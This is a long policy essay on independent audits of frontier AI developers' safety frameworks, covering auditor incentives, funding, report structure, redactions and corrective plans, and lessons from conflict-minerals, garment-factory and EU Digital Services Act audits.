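The other side of the formula, the expected loss, is weak too. AI evaluators have no licence to lose, and other evaluators rarely get the access needed to repeat their work. A small nonprofit also can't pay more than it has. If *L* were $10 million instead of $40 million, repeating one audit in five would raise the expected loss only to $2.4 million, less than the $5 million at stake in the example. Making a small evaluator less dependent on any one developer may therefore work better than threatening it with larger fines.

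Some evaluators resist the pressure the formula describes. METR, for example, published unwelcome findings about Anthropic's August Risk Report. A nonprofit whose value lies in its credibility may have a good deal to lose by hiding such findings.

Developers can also weaken a test by limiting the auditor's time, even without influencing its conclusion. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but received only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the lack of time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

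For large firms, the fees at stake may come from work other than evaluation. Accenture, now an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, also promotes the company's AI tools to businesses through a partnership. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Nothing suggests that Accenture has done anything similar, but the fees at stake when it assesses Anthropic include its income from the partnership.

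Evaluators' careers also tie them to AI companies. Few people can run these tests well, and many of them learned how at AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, who led the paper proposing AI Assurance Levels. Former employees are useful because they know where a company's tests are likely to be weak. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators may still own shares in a former employer, often ones they cannot sell for some time, or may hope to work for a company they are assessing. An evaluator's personal *F* could then be much larger than the organisation's.

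### Changing who pays and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. Even $10 million could pay for several AAL-2 audits.

Competition law is one difficulty, because competitors would be pooling money for a shared service. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. A bigger weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. A company that disliked its assessments could stop paying, so the fund's managers would have much the same incentive to please it as an auditor has to please a large client. A compulsory levy would avoid this, but only governments could impose one.

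A third party could choose the auditor even if the developer still paid. In Gujarat a computer assigns pollution auditors at random. This suits pollution audits better than AI audits, because many firms can measure soot but only a handful of organisations can judge a test for biological weapons capability or protect a developer's secrets. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that assignments of more than one year may be preferable where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For AI, a third party could draw a team from a short list of those qualified in each subject and appoint it for two or three years. The developer could object to a choice, but only for a stated reason such as a conflict of interest.

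Insurers might be better clients for auditors than developers are, because insurers lose money when an auditor misses a danger. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example, in which local entrepreneurs responded to an 1865 boiler explosion at a German brewery by founding an association that both inspected and insured boilers. TÜV SÜD grew out of that association, but it inspected the Brumadinho dam for the dam's owner, not for an insurer. In the factory audits, auditors reported more violations when the brand paid, which also supports changing the client.

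Insurers could estimate the cost of boiler explosions because they were common and local. An AI catastrophe could affect many countries at once and bankrupt any insurer, so insurers would have little reason to pay for audits of risks beyond their policy limits. They might also exclude AI from their cover altogether. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly settle insurers' outstanding requests for such exclusions. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance will work only if the law makes developers clearly liable for the harm they cause. Insurers could still be good clients for audits of smaller risks, such as break-ins by AI agents.

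### Supervising auditors and setting their standards

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. A waiting period makes it harder for auditors to earn a job by pleasing a developer. However, so few people are qualified that a long ban on all such moves could leave auditors short of staff. Under a narrower, more workable rule, former employees could join an auditor at once but could not assess their old company for two years or while they still held its shares. Anyone who led an audit would wait a year before joining the company they had examined.

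The same proposal includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since 2002. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would raise both *p* and *L*. But the new body would need the same scarce experts as the auditors, and the industry could influence it as well. If it only read auditors' paperwork, it could also repeat the failure in Gujarat, where the threat of losing certification achieved little until someone remeasured the pollution. It should have the right to rerun a random sample of tests inside AI companies.

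*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board that would keep revising the methods for AI audits. It calls creating fixed standards harmful, because inconsistent standards multiply and quickly become outdated. ChatGPT gained new underlying models and the ability to handle images in less than a year, so an early standard for it would soon have missed important risks. A model that poses little biological danger today could also become more dangerous as separate tools for designing organisms improve. The board would examine how companies develop models and how seriously staff take safety, as well as the finished models.

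Manheim and colleagues are right that standards need regular revision, but a dated standard can still be useful. AEF-1's simple figure of 20 days let readers see how little time SecureBio had. Frequent revision makes audits harder to compare from year to year, and large developers could use their expertise to steer the board towards tests they already pass. A board would not change who pays the auditor, but it could raise *p* somewhat, because a soft audit is easier to expose when there is an agreed method to compare it with.

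A developer could try much of the Gujarat design before any law requires it. It could pay a fixed fee in advance to an outside body, let that body choose the auditor, and give a second evaluator enough access to repeat a random fifth of the tests. For a $1 million audit, repeating those tests might add around $200,000. The developer should also commit to the arrangement for several years, because otherwise it could withdraw after the first bad report.

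## Reporting the findings and acting on them

An auditor may spend months inside a company, but most people who rely on the audit will see only the published report. The report needs to make clear what the auditor examined, what they found and how sure they are.

### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure covering scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The table adapts their list to an audit of a safety framework.

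| Part | What the auditor should write down | Likely mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, models and departments examined, and anything left out | Readers assume the audit covered everything |
| Framework version and period | The text in force, and the first and last days examined | Readers compare the findings with the wrong rules |
| Assurance level | The AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4 | A three-week test looks as reliable as a year of monitoring |
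| Evidence refused | What the auditor asked for and the company's reason for refusing | Readers take missing evidence as a good sign |
| Findings by severity | Each breach, the clause, how long it lasted and what it could have led to | A late memo looks as bad as a missing filter |
| Judgements | How the auditor interpreted vague clauses, and other reasonable interpretations | An opinion looks like a measurement |
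| The company's reply | Its objections and the auditor's answers | Readers cannot tell which findings the company disputes |

The company should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors. The auditor should keep that draft so that an oversight body can check whether the auditor softened a finding after the company complained.

Under an Illinois law that requires yearly audits from 2028, the audit report must also disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Both requirements are useful, and Brundage and colleagues cite research from financial auditing in which requiring a signature improved results.

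Auditors should grade a breach by the harm it could have caused, because the actual harm depends partly on luck. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months the filters did not run on platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with checks too weak to stop even less sophisticated attackers. Anthropic used a model to search the conversations, and staff who read the most suspicious ones found no clearly concerning misuse. An auditor should still grade this lapse as critical, and a slightly late evaluation as minor.

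### Four possible conclusions

Financial auditors give one of four kinds of opinion, and the same four suit a compliance review.

| Conclusion | When the auditor should give it |
|---|---|
| Clean | The evidence is sufficient and shows no significant breach |
| Qualified | The company complied except in a significant but limited area, or the auditor could not check such an area |
| Adverse | The evidence shows a breach so serious, or so many breaches, that it would mislead readers to say the company complied |
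| No conclusion possible | So much evidence is missing that it could hide a breach of that kind |

An auditor can reach a clean conclusion despite minor breaches, but should still list them. The Illinois law may not require this. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must decide whether the developer "substantially complied" and, if not, explain each deviation. A developer that substantially complied might never have to disclose its minor breaches, which could be early signs of a larger problem.

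Choosing a conclusion is harder when the company withholds evidence. If a developer refuses to hand over a month of filter logs, the auditor can't honestly report that the filter was off. Financial auditors usually qualify their opinion or decline to give one in such cases. But if refusal never led to anything worse, a company with a serious breach would do better to hide the logs than to produce them. This is a good reason to draw unfavourable inferences from a refusal, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. If the company has no good reason to refuse, the auditor should count the control as failed and report that it failed for lack of evidence.

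Sometimes the auditor has all the evidence but a clause in the framework is too vague to apply. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers could then report that they cannot determine compliance with that requirement. The auditor may still be able to reach a conclusion on the rest of the framework.

### How much to publish

Homewood and colleagues describe four options for a company that has had a review. The company can keep the review secret, announce only that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned fixes.

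Keeping a review secret may encourage staff to speak openly, but outsiders gain no assurance from a review they don't know about. A developer could instead announce that a review took place without giving the result. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where an industry association keeps its reviews of plants confidential and a plant may disclose only that one took place. But an AI developer's announcement could easily mislead, because many readers would assume that the company had passed.

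A summary is more useful, but readers may suspect the company of choosing the flattering parts. The reviewer can reduce this suspicion by writing the summary instead, as often happens in finance. A detailed report gives the company the strongest reason to fix its problems and lets other developers learn from those problems. However, it exposes more secrets, and long internal approvals can delay it.

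Even in their most thorough package, Homewood and colleagues would have the company publish only a summary and share detailed results privately with business customers, industry bodies and government. The Illinois law requires more openness, since a developer must publish both a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The deadline is valuable because a company could otherwise hold back bad news until its next model had drawn attention away from it.

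The board and the executives responsible should receive the full audit report, preferably directly from the auditor, because managers criticised in the report might otherwise edit it first. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving other employees a lightly redacted version under a confidentiality agreement. Unlike most outsiders, these employees can recognise a misleading account of their work.

Governments that received detailed results could assure the public that the shorter version was reliable, much as they do with bank examinations. But companies may tell an auditor less if they expect a regulator to read the report. The copy that Illinois requires developers to send to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general is redacted, so those offices cannot vouch for what the company removed. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five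 years afterward, so investigators could seek it later.

### Redactions

An audit report may need redactions for the same reasons as a developer's own risk report. The Illinois bill allowed them for trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law. None of these grounds covers findings that are merely embarrassing, but a company could interpret "trade secrets" broadly to hide them. The auditor can usually publish that a safeguard failed, and for how long, without explaining how to exploit the failure.

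Someone other than the company should judge whether its redactions are fair. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the company showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Under its current policy, Anthropic still decides what to redact from a Risk Report, but in a full external review it withholds from reviewers only what it must for legal reasons. The reviewers then comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them are relevant to a disagreement with the company. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration.

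Anthropic removed one incident entirely from its August 2026 report. It had asked its own model, Mythos 5, to review the draft. According to that review, the incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment, and Anthropic could have published a less specific account of it. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. A developer's own model is not an independent reviewer, but the suggestion is good because developers can often describe an incident in general terms when the details are sensitive.

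Readers can detect a redaction only if the publisher marks it. A useful label would be "120 words removed for security; the auditor agrees; no effect on the conclusion". The auditor should also say which of its conclusions depend on non-public evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), METR lists the non-public material it saw, including five passages missing from Anthropic's public report, and tries to indicate which conclusions draw on such material. If the full text is more worrying than the public version, the auditor should say so in the summary.

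### Corrective plans and re-tests

The OECD recommends corrective action plans with "clearly defined timelines" and measurable indicators when a company's business partner causes harm. A developer that fails an audit should have a similar plan. For each finding, the plan should name the action, the person responsible, the deadline and the test that will show whether the fix worked.

The plan should also deal with the cause. In Anthropic's case, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filter and the logging of dangerous requests. Switching the filter back on would protect those platforms, but the same setting could be active somewhere else. Anthropic concluded that similar problems were now more likely. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every place where staff can use such a setting, and for an alarm that goes off when they use it.

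The auditor should run the re-test and use new questions, because the company may have adjusted its filter to the old ones. Some fixes take time to check. If the board missed a quarterly update, for example, only the papers from later quarters can show that the problem has gone. Once a fix passes, the auditor should mark the finding as closed but leave it in the report, so that readers can see if the same fault returns.

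### When a breach should delay a release

Homewood and colleagues compare three policies for a company that fails a review. The company could carry on as before, delay certain actions (such as training, internal use or public release) until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. They recommend the second policy for ambitious reviews, and suggest that the company decide in advance which areas are key and which actions it will delay.

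The main objection to any delay is that it punishes companies for agreeing to an audit. An audited developer might lose a month while an unaudited competitor with the same fault releases on time. Other companies might then refuse audits or insist on very narrow ones. Delay can also encourage a hasty, inadequate fix, and employees may come to resent the reviews.

This is a strong objection to delaying a release over every breach, because few companies would volunteer for an audit if one late memo could hold up a product. It is much weaker when a key safeguard has failed, because many frameworks already promise to have that safeguard in place before release. A company with such a framework had already committed to the delay, and the audit revealed that it was needed. If the model is already on sale, the company should close the unprotected route until the safeguard works.

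A developer can shorten any delay by scheduling the audit early enough to fix problems before the planned release, and by arranging for the auditor to re-test within a few days. It should not be able to avoid a delay just by rejecting the finding, as Homewood and colleagues' middle policy would allow. An arbitrator could settle such disputes quickly. Audited developers would still be at some competitive disadvantage as long as audits are voluntary, but that does not justify selling a model without a safeguard the company promised.

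### When a conclusion expires

A correct finding that a company followed its rules from January to June stays true, but a finding that its filter works may become outdated. So that readers can tell when it has, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the finding until someone had reviewed the change.

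| Conclusion | What should trigger a new review |
|---|---|
| The filter blocks dangerous requests | A change to the filter, a new route to the model, or a newly discovered way around the filter |
| The model is below a capability threshold | Further training, new tools, or a better method of drawing out its abilities |
| The right people approve releases | A new version of the framework, or a reorganisation of the staff involved |
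| Any of these | A serious incident that casts doubt on it, or the end of a fixed period such as a year |

Developers change their systems so often that a full review after every update would be impossible. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change should require a new review. The auditor can settle this for one company by putting a figure in the report, such as a rise of five points on an agreed test. The company should then warn the auditor before it makes a change of that size.

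New evidence can also show that a conclusion was wrong from the start. After discovering its filter gap, Anthropic corrected the risk estimate it had published in February 2026. An auditor that learns of such a mistake should correct the old report too, because customers may still be relying on it.

### A specimen report

Suppose an auditor tests 40 controls at a developer, which meets 34, partly meets four and fails two. In its framework, the company promises that no customer will use its new model without a filter for biological weapons requests. The filter worked on the public website from the model's release on 3 March, but nobody had connected it to the interface for business customers. The auditor discovered this 70 days later, on 12 May, and the company connected the filter that day.

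| Finding | Result | Severity | Action and deadline | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter on the business interface for 70 days | One control failed | Critical | Hourly automatic check of every route by 15 August; no new model released before then | New test requests on every route |
| No first-quarter update to the board on staff safety reports | One control failed | Moderate | Send the missing update by 15 August | Board papers for the next two quarters |
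| Some test records omit the model version | Two controls partly met | Moderate | Record it automatically by 31 August | 20 random records |
| Some approval memos filed a few days late | Two controls partly met | Minor | Set automatic reminders by 31 August | The next ten memos |

The company met 34 of the 40 controls, so it could advertise that it was "85% compliant". But the score would have been the same if the filter had worked and the company had failed to file an unimportant form instead. If the missing filter had been its only failure, the company would have scored 97.5%, and its business customers could still have used the model without a filter. The company could also raise its score without making anyone safer by adding easy controls that it already met. Ten of these would bring it to 44 out of 50, or 88%.

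A qualified conclusion, that the company complied except on one interface, would be too generous. The framework exists largely to keep people from using a dangerous model without safeguards, and the company let them do so for ten weeks. The auditor should give an adverse conclusion:

> The company did not comply with version 2.1 of its safety framework between 1 January and 30 June 2027. It promised that no customer would use its new model without a filter for biological weapons requests, but business customers could do so for 70 days. Of the other 39 controls we tested, it met 34, partly met four and failed one. None of those five shortfalls disabled a safeguard. We reached this conclusion at AAL-2. The company refused to show us staff messages about the release, so we do not know whether anyone knew about the gap. It replied that it has found no misuse, but we could not confirm this because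 it kept no logs of the unfiltered requests. The filter was working on every route when we last tested it, on 28 June. Readers should stop relying on that result if the company changes the filter, the model or the ways customers reach it. We did not assess whether the framework itself is strict enough.

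## What due diligence and audits achieved in minerals, factories and online platforms

An audit report reduces risk only if companies, customers or governments act on it. Frontier AI has had too few audits to show how often that happens. Mineral buyers, clothing brands and large online platforms have much more experience with due diligence and outside checks, and researchers have measured some of the results.

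### How the OECD's mineral steps became law

In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law with one section meant to reduce the money that armed groups make from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and neighbouring countries. Under a 2012 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, listed companies that need these minerals for their products must ask where the minerals came from. If they may have come from Congo or one of its neighbours, the company must investigate further under a recognised due diligence framework. The OECD's framework is "the only game in town", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026* (2026). The rule requires companies to disclose what they find but does not ban any purchase.

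The original rule also required independent audits. But in 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government could not force companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free". The SEC then suspended the audit requirement except for companies that choose to call a product conflict free, so a company can avoid an audit by not making that claim.

Almost every company files its conflict minerals disclosure without an independent audit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal policy for Congress, counted 1,017 filings in 2023, down from 1,321 in 2014. Only seven of the 2023 filings included an audit. The other figures in GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) are estimates from a random sample of 100 filings, with a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

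| What companies reported in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| They asked where their minerals came from | 97% of all companies that filed |
| They investigated further | 94% of all companies that filed |
| They still could not determine the origin | 62% of those that investigated |
| They could tell whether the minerals had financed armed groups | 15% of those that investigated |

Every company in the last row reported that its minerals had not financed armed groups. There were so few audits that nearly all of these claims are self-declared.

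Companies have trouble tracing minerals partly because a manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers, and 43% of companies complained that suppliers gave incomplete or inaccurate answers to their surveys. About 79% used information from programmes that audit smelters and refiners. But smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets, so some programmes publish only a combined list of countries of origin for all the smelters they audit. A phone maker may learn that its smelter passed without learning where its own tin came from. Similarly, if an AI developer's customers were told only that the developer had passed an audit, they could not tell whether the audit had covered the model they use.

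Nobody in government was checking the accuracy of the few audits that companies filed. In 2016 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department plan how to do this. The department agreed but had not carried out the recommendation by February 2023.

Since January 2021, the European Union has instead required larger importers of the four metals and their ores to follow the OECD's five steps, and national authorities check on them afterwards. In 2022 the rules covered 477 of 8,286 known importers, or about 6%. The EU set the size thresholds so that the companies covered would account for at least 95% of import volumes.

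The European Commission's *Review of the functioning and effectiveness of Regulation (EU) 2017/821* (2024) found a shortage of qualified auditors across the EU and incomplete audit reports. Many importers relied on industry schemes for their due diligence, but the Commission had not yet approved any. In most checks on these importers, the company could not tell the authorities which country its minerals came from, although the law requires it to. The Commission recognised a scheme for the first time in October 2025, according to its *First supply chain due diligence scheme recognised under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2025). That scheme audits smelters for the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body.

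These laws probably changed how companies behave. The OECD reported in 2022 that the share of companies disclosing at least some increased due diligence effort had risen from 31% in 2014 to 53% in 2018. Among smelters and refiners, it rose from 9% to 31%. But these figures are based on what companies reported, and a company can make weak checks look good in a report.

### Standards and practice in five audit programmes

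In 2016 the OECD began assessing five industry programmes that had volunteered, to try to measure how far their practice differed from their descriptions of it. Four of them arranged audits of smelters or refiners. The fifth, ITSCI, traces tin, tantalum and tungsten from African mines to the smelter. The assessors compared each programme's written standards with the OECD's recommendations, then examined what the programme did in practice, partly by watching audits.

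The programmes had about a year to improve their standards before the assessors read them again. The percentages below, from OECD (2018), show what share of the criteria for the five steps each programme fully met.

| Programme | Written standards, 2016 | Practice, 2016 | Written standards, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITSCI | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| London Bullion Market Association | 50% | 47% | 96% |
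| Dubai Multi Commodities Centre | 45% | 29% | 84% |
| Responsible Jewellery Council | 34% | 26% | 74% |
| Responsible Minerals Initiative | 28% | 24% | 88% |

The programmes' average score for written standards rose from 51% to 88%. The assessors measured practice only once, because companies needed time to apply the new rules, and the average score was 41%. The OECD therefore rated all five programmes "partially aligned" in 2018, even ITSCI, which had a perfect score for its written standards. This caution was justified, because a programme can rewrite its standards in a few months without changing how its auditors work.

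The audits had serious weaknesses. Many auditors knew too little about mineral supply chains or the OECD's guidance, and some lacked the critical judgement the job requires. They often checked documents when they should have challenged the company's decisions. In most of the audits that the assessors watched, nobody discussed how to reduce the risks the company had found. The OECD also criticised the programmes for relying on audits, which cover only one point in time, when supply-chain risks need continuous monitoring.

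The assessment was not fully independent of the programmes. All five sat on its advisory group, together with the European Commission and the campaign group Global Witness, and commented on the method and the report. The programmes still received poor marks, which suggests their influence was limited.

ITSCI's later history shows that even a good assessment may reveal little. Under the scheme, government agents attach numbered tags to bags of ore from approved mines. Global Witness' *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) compared the amount of tagged ore from two areas of South Kivu, in eastern Congo, with officials' estimates of what the mines there could produce. It concluded that about 80% of the minerals tagged in one area in early 2021, and 90% in the other, came from illicit sources.

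The following year, Kumi Consulting's *OECD Alignment Assessment of ITSCI* (2023) rated the programme "Fully Aligned" in both design and implementation. Both results can be true, because Kumi assessed whether the programme followed the OECD's recommendations, while Global Witness estimated how much illicit ore got through. Estimates of small mines' output are rough, and Global Witness is a campaign group, but even a large error would leave a lot of ore unexplained.

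The Responsible Minerals Initiative had to decide whether smelters could rely on ITSCI. It considered the assessment and reports from United Nations experts, smelters and others, and found "important gaps" in how ITSCI met its terms. In 2024 it stopped considering recognition of ITSCI for at least a year (Responsible Minerals Initiative, *RMI Update on ITSCI Recognition and Great Lakes Region Due Diligence*). ITSCI (2024) replied that singling out one programme would confuse the industry, and pointed to its full alignment with the OECD's guidance.

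Compute accounting tracks how an AI developer uses its chips. Like Global Witness's check, it does not depend on the company's description of its own procedures.

### Violence and livelihoods near the mines

Congress had hoped the US rule would weaken the armed groups, but GAO found no evidence that it had reduced violence. GAO used data from July 2004 to December 2022 to compare the parts of eastern Congo that the rule was likely to affect most with those it was likely to affect less. Its model allowed for factors including mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence. GAO also found that violence had spread, mainly to areas with small, informal gold mines.

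The likely reason is that gold is easier to smuggle and harder to trace than the other three minerals. Most Congolese gold also goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the US rule does not cover. Armed groups that lost income from tin or tantalum could fight over gold instead. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results.

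Other researchers have found that the law did direct harm. According to a 2023 study that GAO cites, it roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo up to 2016. The study also found evidence that the law reduced employment at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Its author suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join an armed group. Another study, of the years before 2013, found that armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians, perhaps to replace lost income.

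Companies may have made this worse by dropping risky suppliers, which is easier than working with them to reduce the risk. The OECD's assessors noticed that smelters tended to do this. When a company stops buying from eastern Congo, its supply chain is cleaner, but the miners who depended on its orders are worse off.

Security improved near some mines. A US State Department cable from 2017 credited tracing schemes with reducing armed groups' presence and crime around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. In a 2020 report, households in areas with such schemes described less interference by undisciplined soldiers. But IPIS, a Belgian research institute, reported in 2023 that armed groups, army units or criminal networks still interfered at 35% of small mines for these three minerals, and at 55% of small gold mines.

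The EU law's effect is even harder to detect. The Commission's researchers could not demonstrate any direct impact in Congo or Colombia, the two countries they visited. One reason is that the EU buys little from Congo directly, taking about 7% of the country's recorded tantalum exports and almost none of its tin or gold in 2022. IPIS's *EU acknowledges shortcomings of Conflict Minerals Regulation* also points to opaque supply chains, uneven enforcement and too little contact with people in the producing countries.

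These studies are not a fair test of audits alone, because they measured the effects of whole laws, and the US law produced hardly any of the audits it originally called for. Armed groups also have other income. M23, for example, earned an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through a single border crossing. Experts told GAO they would not expect a disclosure rule alone to reduce the violence much. Still, an evaluation should measure harm as well as paperwork, because the law's supporters could have counted thousands of filings as progress while the violence continued.

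### Two factory disasters

Clothing brands began sending auditors to their suppliers in the 1990s, after campaigners exposed child labour and dangerous conditions. Two disasters showed that the auditors could miss serious hazards.

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Many workers could not escape because exits were locked and windows were barred. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety, after an inspection by a local subcontractor. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire as part of an extortion plot, but this does not explain why a certified factory had so few ways out. RINA has denied responsibility. Victims' families took an OECD complaint to Italy's National Contact Point,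 but RINA did not sign the agreement that resulted from mediation.

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had checked two of its five clothing factories against a code that many European retailers used. The code covered matters such as wages, working hours and fire safety, but not the building's structural safety. The owner had added floors without proper permission. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse, and a bank on a lower floor kept its staff away, but factory managers ordered their workers back in.

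The auditors at Ali Enterprises should have found the danger because their standard covered fire safety, whereas those at Rana Plaza could have followed the code fully and still missed the danger there. An audit of a safety framework could likewise miss a risk that its standard covers, or one that its standard leaves out.

Auditors also have to deal with false records. Factories commonly keep one set of timesheets for auditors and another for paying workers, and managers may coach staff on what to say. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour researcher at Cornell University, and his colleagues studied tens of thousands of factory audits from 2011 to 2017 and judged that nearly half relied on false or unreliable information. Brands share the blame, because a brand that demands low prices and fast delivery but threatens to drop a supplier over excessive overtime gives the supplier a strong reason to hide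 it.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. It differed from earlier factory audits in several ways:

- Brands paid into a central organisation according to how much they bought, and it employed or hired the engineers. Factories did not choose or pay their inspectors.
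- Engineers inspected the structure, wiring and fire safety of every building, and the organisation published the results with a deadline for each repair.
- Brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, for example through loans or larger orders.
- If a factory refused to cooperate, every brand had to stop buying from it.
- Unions held half the seats on the governing committee and could take a brand to binding arbitration.

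The engineers found more than 80,000 hazards in the first 1,100 or so factories, and had a few buildings evacuated because the structure could have failed at any time. By the end of the first agreement in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections. Inspectors went back to check the repairs, so this figure is much better evidence than a factory's own statement. But most repairs took much longer than planned, and many factories still lacked important equipment such as fire alarms. More than 100 factories lost the right to supply the brands.

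In 2016 the unions also took two brands to arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the companies had failed to make their suppliers complete repairs on time. Both companies settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

Binding terms may be only part of the reason for the Accord's success. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, rejected the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which did not give unions an equal say and put weaker legal obligations on brands. Yet by the end of 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. The two programmes counted repairs differently, and competition from the Accord may have pushed the Alliance to do more. But like the Accord, the Alliance used qualified engineers, published its findings and cut off factories that refused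 to make repairs, and these features may have mattered at least as much as arbitration.

The Accord also had gaps. In July 2017 a boiler explosion killed at least ten people at a factory its engineers had inspected. The inspections did not cover boilers. The Accord later added them, as a programme should after an accident outside its scope. The Accord also left wages and most other working conditions to the older kind of audit.

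Nobody can prove how many deaths the repairs prevented. Bangladesh has not had another clothing factory collapse on the scale of Rana Plaza, but such disasters were rare before 2013 too. The strongest evidence of improvement is the thousands of fire doors, sprinklers and reinforced columns that factories lacked before the repairs.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for auditing an AI developer, because it requires technology companies to manage risks from their own products. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic" risks, such as illegal content and threats to fundamental rights or public health, and take steps to reduce them. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, by an auditor the platform chooses and pays. The law forbids fees that depend on the result and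 limits an auditor to ten years in a row with one client, but the auditor still has a reason to please the platform.

For each legal duty, the auditor can conclude that the platform complied, that it complied but the auditor has comments, or that it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The counts of platforms below come from Compact (2026), and the shares of individual conclusions come from KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms.

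| Result | First year (2024) | Second year (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms that had to have an audit | 19 | 23 |
| Platforms with a negative overall opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Individual conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual conclusions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual conclusions: negative | 11% | 6% |

Almost every platform failed its audit overall, even though most individual conclusions were favourable. Readers who see only the overall opinion cannot tell a platform that broke one minor rule from one that ignored its main duties. The share of negative conclusions nearly halved in a year, which could mean that platforms improved, that auditors became more lenient, or that auditors declined to judge the hardest questions.

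The hardest questions for platform auditors are about risk management. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 audit reports from the first year of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risk and whether its safeguards matched the risks it had listed, but rarely judged the quality of the assessment. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits, and their methods came largely from financial auditing.

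The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not specify how thorough a risk assessment must be. Platforms tell auditors which benchmarks they used to measure their own compliance, and the auditors may comment on them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes this disclosure as useful because outsiders can at least see and criticise the benchmarks. But a platform that sets the standard for its own compliance has much the same advantage as an AI developer that writes its own safety framework.

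The law requires a platform to assess risks again before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when this duty applies. They did not say whether any particular launch required a new assessment, because they would have had to define "critical impact". OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on when a duty applied, and an auditor who only recommends clearer wording would leave such a dispute unresolved.

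Some researchers favour more direct tests. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines how auditors could sample a platform's content and check it against the law. Auditors could use a sample to estimate how much illegal material users see, which they could not do from a description of the moderation process. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a sample of real conversations in which the filter should have acted.

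### The auditor that X replaced

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter) in 2024, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on a platform's risk management. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up could itself create risk.

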